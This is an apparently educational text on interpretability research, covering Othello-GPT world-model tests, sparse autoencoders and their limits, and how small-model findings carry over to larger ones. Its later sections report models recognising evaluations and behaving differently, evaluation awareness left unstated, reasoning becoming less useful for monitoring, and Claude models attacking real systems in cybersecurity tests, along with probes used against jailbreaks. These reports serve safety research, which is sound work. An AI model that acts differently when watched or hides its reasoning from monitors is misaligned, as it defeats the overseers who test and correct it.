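Networks may need more than heuristics to play games well. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, represents its best future moves and depends on these representations in certain positions. But Leela receives the board as its input, so this doesn't show that a model can reconstruct a board from moves.

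### Two routes to the same board

A high share of legal moves is weak evidence that a model follows the rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

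"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed two better tests. Compression takes two move sequences that reach the same position and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Distinction takes two different positions and looks for continuations that are legal in only one. The distinction score below is the share of these continuations that the model correctly allows from one position and rejects from the other. The paper applied both tests to both versions of Othello-GPT and to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan.

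| Training data | State decoded by a probe | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Othello games | 98% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello games | 91% | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Random routes in Manhattan | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Shortest routes in Manhattan | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Vafa and colleagues describe the models in all their domains as much less coherent than they appear, but the Othello-GPT trained on random games is a clear exception. When they replaced 10% of its moves with other legal moves chosen at random, 97% of its games stayed legal, compared with 5% for the model trained on championship games.

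The championship model could have a mostly correct board despite its compression score of 0.00. A position fails if the model rejects even one move in 30 sampled continuations, which gives 1,500 chances to fail when 50 moves are left. A model that independently rejected just 0.1% of moves would pass only 22% of the time, and one that rejected 1% would almost never pass. The championship model also had less than 1% as many training games as the model it was compared with, so either strategic play or lack of data could have caused the difference.

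Vafa, Chang and colleagues later fine-tuned models on small datasets that gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). A model that organises games by board should extend a label to other games that reach the same board. Their Othello models tended to group boards by their legal next moves instead. This fits the finding that the final layers represent legal moves more than the board, since fine-tuning may simply build on what those layers already represent. The result is still evidence against the idea that the model organises games mainly by board.

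In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) argue for the world model hypothesis. They trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that the models learned similar board features. The decodable board is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network, but this finding doesn't answer the objections about coherence.

### From the board to text

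Arguments about language models in general often cite Othello-GPT. *From Tokens to States* (2026) calls it the cleanest demonstration that language models contain world models. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues more narrowly that the experiments establish that the model uses a representation within Othello. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models mostly have world models only in the sense that researchers can decode some of the state. The narrower readings fit the evidence better. Random games cover Othello evenly, and the moves determine what is on all 64 squares. Most text is more like championship play, because people write it for a purpose and leave a lot out.

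Researchers can label facts about the world, such as a city's location, but they also need to know how well the text alone predicts those labels. Garg repeated the baseline test on published probes of language models, using only the letters and words in the input. For probes that read a user's age, gender, education or social status from a conversation, the baseline scored 92–98%, about as well as the probes. It also predicted whether a comparison between two numbers was true with 97–99% accuracy. But a baseline trained on those comparisons dropped to chance on statements about Spanish translations, while the published truth probes still scored 97%. Students who build truth or deception probes should therefore test them on a different kind of statement from the ones used in training.

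Testing coherence is harder, because the tester has to know when two texts describe the same situation. Small puzzles make this possible, and Vafa and colleagues used ones in which language models got clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it consistently allowed the same further statements in only 21% of cases. The best model scored 53%. Those models are more than two years old, and newer ones may do much better. A class could test them with prompts alone, without access to their weights.

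## Pretrained sparse autoencoders and feature browsers

Training the probes that read Othello boards required a label for every square. Nobody has labels for most of what a language model represents, or even a list of things to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find feature directions without labels. The method assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a much larger set, as in the toy superposition network.

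### What an SAE computes

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one token, and rewrites it as a longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $z$ are the latents. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the reconstruction adds up these directions in proportion to $z$. It helps to keep "latent" for what the SAE learned and "feature" for what the model represents, because they may not match. The standard training loss has two terms:

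$$L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises the sum of the latents' activations. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Developers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the directions.

L0 is the average number of nonzero latents per input. For $z = (0, 1.2, 0, 0.3)$, L0 is 2 and the penalised sum is 1.5. Penalising the sum also makes active latents too weak. If a single latent should have strength $a$, the loss $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. Newer designs control the count more directly. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input, BatchTopK selects the largest across a whole batch, and JumpReLU zeroes any latent below a learned threshold.

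Some latents never activate on a test set. These dead latents waste capacity, and developers try to revive them by reinitializing their weights during training or adding a term to the loss.

### Synthetic data first

ARENA's exercises include training an SAE on the toy network with five features in two dimensions. After students restart the dead latents, the SAE recovers all five feature directions.

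Harder synthetic data give worse results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200, where a feature counts as recovered if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. With more realistic frequencies, where a few features are common and most are rare, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common features.

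This test is crowded, with a fifth as many active features as dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, used a less crowded one, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at once. They also made features correlated and arranged them in hierarchies, so that a "golden retriever" feature, for example, could be active only if "dog" was. Their SAEs had 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

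An F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into a number from 0 to 1, measured how well each latent's activity matched its closest true feature. The best design reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the true labels reached 0.97. The design with the best reconstruction was among the worst at finding features. A student can train one of these SAEs in 15–20 minutes on a fast GPU and see that a falling reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better latents.

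Sparse autoencoders cannot isolate some features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone gives no reason to separate two features that always occur together.

### Working with a released SAE

GPT-2 small and Gemma have no true directions to compare an SAE's latents with. Students rarely train SAEs for these models themselves, because researchers have released sets for both. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers the Gemma 2 models, with SAEs of roughly 16,000 to a million latents, and Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 family. The SAELens software library loads released SAEs and trains new ones. On the Neuronpedia website, anyone can look up a latent, see the text that activates it most and read a suggested label.

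A typical exercise has four steps:

1. Read the latent's strongest examples.
2. Propose a label.
3. Write new sentences that should or shouldn't activate the latent, predict the result for each, and run them.
4. Change the latent and see whether the model's output changes as the label suggests.

For the last step, a student can steer the model by adding a multiple of the latent's direction $d_j$ to the activation, or ablate the latent by subtracting its contribution, $z_j d_j$. Editing the original activation is safer than substituting the SAE's reconstruction, because the reconstruction also lacks everything the SAE failed to capture.

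The third step catches labels that fit only the strongest examples, which a student who read just those examples would have no reason to doubt. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) examines a Gemma Scope latent that an automatic labeller described as responding to mentions of living rooms. In English, the latent separated sentences with and without "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But the latent responded more weakly to translations of the phrase in all 15 languages tested, and not at all to the French one. Its AUC on French sentences was 0.64.

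Another latent, labelled as responding to researchers' names, identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989. Its strongest examples may have been Italian surnames in reference lists, with other Italian words among the weaker ones.

A simple precaution before labelling a latent is to sample examples from every range of activation strength, including some where the latent is inactive. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in their automatic labelling. They also recommend giving frequent latents more weight when averaging label scores. Otherwise, thousands of rare latents with obvious meanings can hide a few uninterpretable ones that are active on much of the text.

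### Attribution graphs

A label describes one latent, while an attribution graph shows how latents affect each other on one prompt. The graphs usually rely on transcoders, relatives of SAEs that read an MLP's input and predict its output. The nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the candidate next tokens and error terms for whatever the transcoders missed. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another:

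$$\text{edge}_{s \to t} = z_s \cdot \frac{\partial\, (\text{input to } t)}{\partial z_s}$$

If the source latent has an activation of 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the edge weight is 0.6. The software computes this gradient with the attention patterns and normalisation scales frozen. A full graph is too large to read, so the software prunes the nodes and edges that contribute little to the answer.

ARENA's students first build such a graph from scratch, writing the code that computes each gradient and prunes the result. They then use circuit-tracer, a library that does both and makes it easier to group latents and run interventions. This order makes sense because the finished graph doesn't show the choices made in building it. For the prompt about Mary and John, a graph with frozen attention can show a name mover copying "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not the S-inhibition heads steering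 the name mover away from "John", because they act by changing where it attends. Students who have written the line that freezes attention are more likely to notice this omission.

### Latents with missing cases

The sparsity penalty itself can cause a latent to stay off for some inputs that fit its description. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. An SAE whose latents match these directions uses both for the token "short", with a total activation of 2. It could instead give the "short" latent a direction halfway between the two and turn the "starts with S" latent off for this word. One latent with activation $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ then reconstructs the same vector perfectly, at a lower penalty.

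Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. They produced it with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions, so overlap between features wasn't the cause. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent, but when one could occur only alongside another, it merged them as described. The general feature was active on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, so by the arithmetic above, merging lowers the average activation for the pair from 0.30 to 0.27. This reduction is small, but nothing in the loss offsets it.

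They then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent in layer 3 looks like a "starts with S" detector and has an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't activate on "short", where a latent for that word does. Ablating the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the part of the latent's direction that pointed towards "starts with S", ablating it had almost no effect, so the "short" latent was carrying the information about the letter.

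"A is for Absorption" found some absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of released ones, and found more in wider and sparser SAEs. Its measure counts only clear cases, so it probably underestimates the problem. Absorption matters most when someone uses a latent as an alarm, because a latent for deception could miss certain kinds of deception and still look fine on its Neuronpedia page.

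Smith and colleagues see Matryoshka SAEs as a promising remedy. These SAEs train the first few latents to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which encourages those latents to learn general concepts.

### A different seed finds different latents

If SAEs found the model's own set of features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched latents between the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the directions the latents read from and once using the directions they write to. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

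SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, although shared ones were easier to label on average.

Agreement between seeds depends on the SAE's design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement, using smaller SAEs with the older sum penalty, and Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with this penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. But the disagreement is large enough that a student who can't find a latent for some concept shouldn't conclude that the model doesn't represent it, since an SAE trained with another seed might have one.

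Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Students who match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 may therefore find more agreement than they would with SAEs trained from different seeds.

### High scores from random networks

Readable labels are not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each sampled latent, then used the label to judge which highlighted words really activated the latent. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random copies scored about as well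 as the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word similarly each time, so an SAE can find a latent for a single word, which is very easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latent activations spread over more tokens in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things, but in random models they stayed concentrated on a few. Students can repeat the comparison with Pythia's step 0 checkpoint.

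Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. One version had fixed random output directions, another had fixed random input weights, and a third could adjust its output directions but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. They report these scores for Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
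| Quality of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

SAEs may still learn something. In the first two versions, half of the SAE trains normally. In the third, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along something it learned. But an SAE can evidently score well without having found the model's features, so a high score on these tests is weak evidence that it has found them.

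### Comparisons with simple probes

Another way to judge SAEs is to test whether they help with a task someone cares about. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page, and trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Some classifiers used up to 128 SAE latents, and others used the raw activations with logistic regression or one of four other standard methods.

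Comparing the best of many SAE classifiers with a single baseline would favour SAEs, so the researchers chose one method for each task, as a practitioner would. They picked the method that did best on validation data, measured it on separate test data, and compared the results with and without SAE classifiers among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAEs lowered the average score slightly. SAEs gave no average improvement with scarce or unbalanced data. They also did worse than plain logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often when the test data differed from the training data.

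An earlier Anthropic study had reported a small advantage for SAEs when the classifier could use every token in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues initially saw something similar when letting SAEs use all the tokens raised the share of tasks SAEs won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when the baseline could use all the tokens too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe this as a pattern in which early results looked promising for SAEs, but the gains vanished once they had built a strong baseline.

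In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a similar result on a safety task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply) and tested them on others. A linear probe scored an AUC of 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent couldn't even fit the training examples. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

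This, together with other groups' negative results, led the team to give basic SAE research a lower priority. They said SAEs weren't useless but were unlikely to transform the field, and that researchers had probably invested too much in them.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test was partly misdirected. Even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the probe, because a classifier that uses only a few clear concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a close second would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested the SAEs had missed the relevant concepts. Both points seem fair. A probe is the natural choice for people who already have labelled examples of what they want to detect, and the experiment is less informative about cases where they don't.

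### When nobody knows what to look for

The best argument for SAEs is their use in exploration. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have done well without detecting harm. They fixed this before running the comparison, so the winning probe had also benefited from an SAE.

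Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a dataset of human and AI writing. A latent that mostly responded to punctuation separated the two fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They later found the same flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and reading the passages that activated it most. The SAE was mainly more convenient, because its latents already had pages on Neuronpedia and it offered several leads rather than one.

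A 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), is titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". Marks sees a wider use for them. In one experiment, a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues removed the latents that looked gender-related, without needing any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed, but removing latents could still be useful where no such shortcut exists.

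### SAEs in late 2026

SAEs are now one tool among several. ARENA still teaches them, but much of its SAE material now covers circuits and attribution graphs. DeepMind lowered the priority of its SAE research but later released Gemma Scope 2, which gives students newer models to explore. Some researchers have gone back to studying neurons directly.

It is also still hard to tell whether one SAE is better than another. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Two of them, which are based on how removing latents affects a classifier, could give an SAE a lower score the longer it trained. Chanin also trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On nine versions of the measures, the best variant was different for each seed. The most reliable measure used the 113 tasks that Kantamneni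 and colleagues collected, but even it had limited ability to distinguish similar SAEs. Students who compare two SAEs for a project should therefore train each with several seeds, or choose SAEs different enough that the difference in scores clearly exceeds the noise.

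## Which findings carry over to larger models

Researchers developed SAEs for use on large language models, but most other lessons in these courses come from networks too small for practical use. Such a lesson can include a concept, a method, a specific mechanism and a way of working, and each needs separate evidence before anyone relies on it in a larger model.

| What might carry over | Example | Evidence that it does |
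|---|---|---|
| A concept | Superposition | The larger model has the property that the concept describes |
| A method | Activation patching | Its answers about the larger model agree with independent checks |
| A mechanism | The two-head induction circuit | The larger model produces the behaviour through the same steps |
| A way of working | Testing an explanation on new inputs | People who practised on small models do better work on large ones |

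Evidence that a concept, circuit or method carries over to larger models is not evidence that the others do. The usual test for induction heads, which uses repeated random tokens, runs on a model of any size, but it misses the concept-level heads that Llama-2-7B uses when it translates. GPT-2's induction heads partly use Q-composition instead of K-composition, so the concept of composition carries over better than the exact circuit. A student who learned to run random-head controls on GPT-2 small can use them on any transformer, even one with no familiar circuit.

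### The argument from small to large

When a larger model's weights are closed, or an experiment on it would cost too much, people sometimes infer its mechanism from a small model. They conclude that anyone who looked for the mechanism in the larger model would find it. This requires four premises:

1. The small model really uses the mechanism.
2. The larger model's data and training reward the same mechanism.
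3. Nothing that appears at scale replaces the mechanism or hides it.
4. The method that found it in the small model can still detect it in the larger one.

If each premise is 80% likely given the ones before it, all four hold with a probability of $0.8^4$, or about 41%, so the argument is weaker than any of its steps. The mechanism might still be present if a premise is false.

Even the findings about small models are open to doubt. Researchers still disagree about how the modular-addition transformer multiplies, and the 26-head IOI circuit reproduces few of GPT-2 small's mistakes. It is best to carry over only the part of a finding that the small-model evidence supports. For modular addition, that part is the periodic representation of numbers, which language models also use.

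The training pressures can also differ. Training a network repeatedly on 3,800 sums, with weight decay, strongly favours a compact algorithm. A language model is trained on sums scattered through an enormous amount of other text, and may do well enough by memorising how last digits add. This objection is weaker for induction heads, because text of every kind repeats names and phrases, and a model of any size can lower its loss by copying them. Researchers can test this premise by changing what training rewards, as Şahin and colleagues did for copying.

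Larger models can also use alternative mechanisms, such as the function-vector heads that contribute more than induction heads to few-shot learning. One component can also be replaced by several more specialized ones. Cammarata trained versions of the image model InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, a single neuron detected many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. Someone who found the general car neuron in a small version might find no equivalent in a large one, although the large one still detects cars. Small-model findings are still useful, but these cases limit how broadly they apply. Induction heads still copy in large models, and comparing several sizes from one family shows where their role begins to shrink.

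A search may also fail because of the method. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's researchers gave the median neuron in a one-layer language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B is far higher, at 90%. The three studies used different models and scoring rules, so nobody can say how much of the increase comes from better tools. But if Cammarata is right, the small model's results made large models seem less interpretable than they are.

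One remedy is a positive control, which checks whether the method can find something researchers already know is in the larger model. Another is to test the method's assumptions in that model. For example, deep models might represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make a direction found in one layer useless in another. Shone and Dunlap tested this partly by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them.

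In the study of larger models, findings from small ones are most useful for deciding what to look for. When the larger model's weights are available, testing a finding directly on that model gives much better evidence than extrapolating from a small one.

### Circuit analysis in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of whether the classroom methods carry over to larger models. It applies direct logit attribution, attention pattern analysis and activation patching to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, about 36 times as many as GPT-2 small.

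The task was to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam, by giving the letter of the right answer. Smaller versions of Chinchilla can't do this.

| Model size | Correct when scored by letter | Correct when scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25%, so the 7-billion-parameter model knows some answers but can't choose the matching letter. It also failed at questions that needed no knowledge, such as which of four options matched a given word fragment. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, rather than inherently hard to learn. Either way, a researcher with only the smaller models would have had no mechanism for this task to study.

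The methods worked in Chinchilla, the largest model. Direct logit attribution identified 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs), less than 1% of the model's total, that together supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the correct answer's letter. Lieberum and colleagues then copied the outputs of all these components from a run on one question into a run on another. The model mostly switched to the first question's answer and recovered most of its usual accuracy. The questions came from six topics that Chinchilla handles especially well, so the result may be cleaner than it would be on the whole exam.

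The attention patterns showed that the important heads attend to the answer letters themselves. This ruled out a mechanism that a student who has just learned about induction heads might expect, in which the model copies each letter onto the text of its answer, attends to the right text and reads off the letter. Each letter comes before its answer, and a position in a GPT-like model can't receive information from later positions, so the letter's position can't record whether the answer after it is right.

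When the larger model answers a multiple-choice question, "correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. The model has most likely identified that answer by the time these heads act. Earlier heads, called content gatherers, carry information from the text of the right answer to the last token, where it helps form the queries of the correct letter heads. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers in much the same way, by changing the name movers' queries. A student who understands Q-composition can follow both circuits, even though they do different jobs.

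Lieberum and colleagues were less successful at explaining what the correct letter heads compute. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D form the corners of a tetrahedron. They guessed that the heads pick out "the Nth item in a list", and tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the separators or removing the introductory sentence made little difference. But when random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced the usual letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the full model did badly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

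The heads therefore seem to use both an item's place in the list and something specific to the letters A to D. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when patched. They described their findings as relatively noisy and at times contradictory.

Researchers could locate the important components among Chinchilla's thousands, as they had in GPT-2 small. In both models, it was harder to say what those components do on unfamiliar prompts, so size wasn't the main obstacle. Chinchilla's weights aren't public, but students could try the same changes to the answer labels on an open model that answers multiple-choice questions well.

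Later work on large models often uses finer units than whole heads and MLPs. Attribution graphs, for instance, trace individual latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One successor to the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts from a middle layer by averaging, over many token positions, how changes in that layer affect later layers. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into clusters, fits each cluster separately and mostly discards those with poor readouts. In their preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Students can try it on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in a browser.

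### What post-training and reasoning add

GPT-2 small and Pythia never went through post-training, which now also teaches assistants to act as agents and reason at length before answering. This training produces behaviour that no small base model has.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda describes how Anthropic's tests at first found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had realised they were tests. Researchers compared its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could resume looking for misalignment.

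A student can practise the same arithmetic on GPT-2 small with happy and sad sentences. The method carries over to larger models, but GPT-2 small has no comparable awareness of tests to study.

Some newer methods depend on capable models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

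The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward true or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. Copies of GPT-2 small would probably write descriptions too poor to be useful, but a course could use the trained versions that the researchers have released for popular open models.

Long written reasoning also makes patching harder. In an IOI prompt, the model gives its answer in one forward pass, at a known position. A reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens before answering. If it had as many heads as Chinchilla, there would be about 51 million combinations of head and position to patch. A patch near the start could also change the next word, and the patched and original runs would then contain different text, so their positions would no longer line up. These models usually choose words partly at random,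 so a researcher has to repeat each run many times to measure an average effect.

The written reasoning provides evidence that is unavailable from GPT-2 small, and reading it is often the easiest way to begin. But it may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

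### What researchers now recommend

Nanda, first author on the modular-addition study, no longer recommends new research on toy algorithmic models. By 2025, Nanda thought the field had learned the main lesson, that people can sometimes interpret such models, and that more specific findings were unlikely to generalise from anything so artificial. Nanda still recommends that learners write code for patching and probes on a simple model such as GPT-2 small, then start research within a month. The two recommendations are compatible if methods carry over to larger models better than specific mechanisms do.

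In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued more broadly that attempts to reverse-engineer whole models, including its own, had made disappointing progress, and that most existing techniques struggled with agents and long chains of thought. The team recommended choosing a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a safety goal. For example, a researcher might try to discover the hidden goal of a model deliberately trained to have one, or predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team advised starting with simple methods, such as prompting and probes, and designing new ones only if those fail.

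The team also found that the skills and tastes of interpretability researchers were useful on problems outside traditional interpretability. This is some evidence that a way of working carries over, but it comes from experienced researchers judging their own work. Students who have spent a few weeks on GPT-2 small may not have acquired the same skills.

A commenter on the post objected that it's nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Another critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to using interpretability tools while judging success by a downstream metric. A steering vector could improve such a metric without anyone learning why it works. The Google DeepMind team does leave room for curiosity, and in the talk Nanda recommends exploring for about two weeks before looking for a task that can show whether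 the findings are true and useful.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction too. Lindsey writes that it used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason is the need to investigate incidents such as recent ones in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. These reasons concern what safety work needs now, so they don't show that findings from small models are wrong.

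Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding networks through their own neurons and circuits may be far better than the field feared, and reports similar results for neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

Defenders of small models point to how other sciences began. Mendel studied heredity in peas, whose traits are easy to count and cross, and cancer researchers test drugs in mice even though many of them later fail in people. In a network that computes a simple logical formula, a researcher can sometimes trace every step and see whether the network learned the intended structure or a shortcut. The aim is to learn what a real explanation requires before asking which principles hold in larger models.

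This is a good argument for learning concepts and standards of evidence on small models, but a weaker one for expecting the same mechanisms in large ones. Mice and people inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor, whereas a logic network and Claude may share an architecture and a training method but almost no data. The comparison with medicine also implies that somebody has to test the findings on large models, just as treatments are tested in people. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* similarly urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, and not only toy problems that illustrate a method.

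### Verdicts on the teaching models

| Teaching model | What carries over | What doesn't, or remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled transformers | Checking a method against a known answer | A pass says little about trained models |
| Toy superposition network | The concept, most plausibly for the residual stream | The tidy geometry; superposition in MLP neurons |
| Modular-addition transformer | Periodic representations of numbers | The complete algorithm |
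| Othello-GPT | Testing a probe by editing what it reads | A coherent world model learned from ordinary text |
| Two-layer attention-only models | Induction heads for copying | Induction heads as the main source of few-shot learning |
| GPT-2 small | Patching, composition and self-repair | The 26-head IOI circuit as a whole |
| Pythia | The main steps of simple circuits, within the Pythia family | Which heads do the work; what post-training changes |

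## Research habits that small settings encourage wrongly

Courses use small models that researchers have already explained. This keeps the exercises manageable, but it may give students the wrong expectations about unexplained models. Six student habits seem most likely to cause trouble later: expecting every model to hide a neat algorithm, choosing tasks because they are clean, generalising from one prompt template or random seed, treating an attention pattern or a label as an explanation, stopping once they find a circuit, and skipping simple baselines such as prompting the model.

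Researchers clearly make these mistakes, but it is much less certain that coursework causes them, because nobody has compared people who learned on toy networks with people who started on large models. The evidence comes mostly from mentors' observations. Neel Nanda, who has supervised many newcomers, describes people who write detailed proposals about toy models without planning to check the result in a real one. He also finds that novices neglect dull explanations, such as that the first MLP layer matters on every input and not just on the prompt they are studying.

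These habits may have other causes. People who already like neat algorithms may be more likely to choose toy models. The philosophy students who couldn't get from one intriguing prompt to a general claim were using an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and neuroscientists have made similar mistakes with brain scans.

### Neat algorithms and clean tasks

Students who start the modular-addition exercise usually know that a formula exists, so they keep looking until they find it. In Llama3-8B, arithmetic seems to rely on many neurons that each respond to a rough pattern, and a student who expects a formula there too might dismiss those neurons as noise. A teacher could correct this habit by giving students two unlabelled checkpoints of the modular-addition network, one from the end of memorisation and one from the end of training. Both get the training sums right, but only the later one uses a compact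 method. A student who reports finding no short description should earn full marks if they can show what they tried.

Clean tasks are attractive because automated tests need a single right answer and patching needs prompts that line up token by token. These are good reasons for choosing a first exercise, but not for choosing a research question. The usual test for induction heads uses a task that is about as clean as possible, and it misses concept-level induction heads. Nanda sees a related problem in circuit research, where people who had found a circuit for a clean task often had no obvious next question.

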